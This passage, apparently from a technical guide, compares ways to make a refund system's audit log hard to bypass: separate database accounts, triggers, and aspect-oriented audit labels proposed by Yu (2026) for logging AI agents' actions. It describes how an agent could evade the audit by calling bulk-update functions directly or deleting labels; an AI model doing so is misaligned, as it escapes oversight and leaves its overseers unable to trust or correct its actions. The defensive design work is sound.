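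An agent could still bypass the component by calling `db.update_all` directly. To prevent this, the team can run the component as a separate service with its own database account. Only that account may change refunds, and it may add audit entries but not edit or delete them. The direct call would then fail with a permission error, as long as the tests use the same permissions as the live system.

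Another option is a database trigger, a small program that the database runs whenever a row changes. It catches bulk updates from any part of the code. But it can identify only the database account that made the change, so the application still has to pass the clerk's identity to the database.

Yu (2026), in *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited*, describes a third design, which uses aspect-oriented programming. An aspect is a piece of code that runs before, after or around other functions. Developers write the audit logic once and attach it with a one-line label above each function that needs it:

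```rust
#[aspect(AuditTrailAspect::new(store))]
fn cancel_refund(...)
```

Compiling the program adds the audit code to the labelled function. Yu proposes this for recording the actions of AI agents, where logging code tends to be scattered and inconsistent, but the technique would work equally well for refunds. An agent could rewrite the whole body of `cancel_refund` without affecting the audit entry. However, it could delete the label or omit it from a new function, and the faster `cancel_all` would still bypass the labelled function.

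The order of aspects also matters. If a permission check runs first and refuses a request, an audit aspect inside it never runs, so the log doesn't record the attempt. To log refused attempts, a team has to place the audit aspect outside the permission check.

With any of these designs, a mistake in the shared component affects every entry. Yu's short code sample may contain such a mistake. When a function fails, the sample records the function's name and the error but leaves all other fields, including the time and session, at their defaults. Unless those defaults supply the real time and session, every error entry would lack them. The refund team should therefore require a second reviewer for any change to the audit component, its database permissions or its tests.
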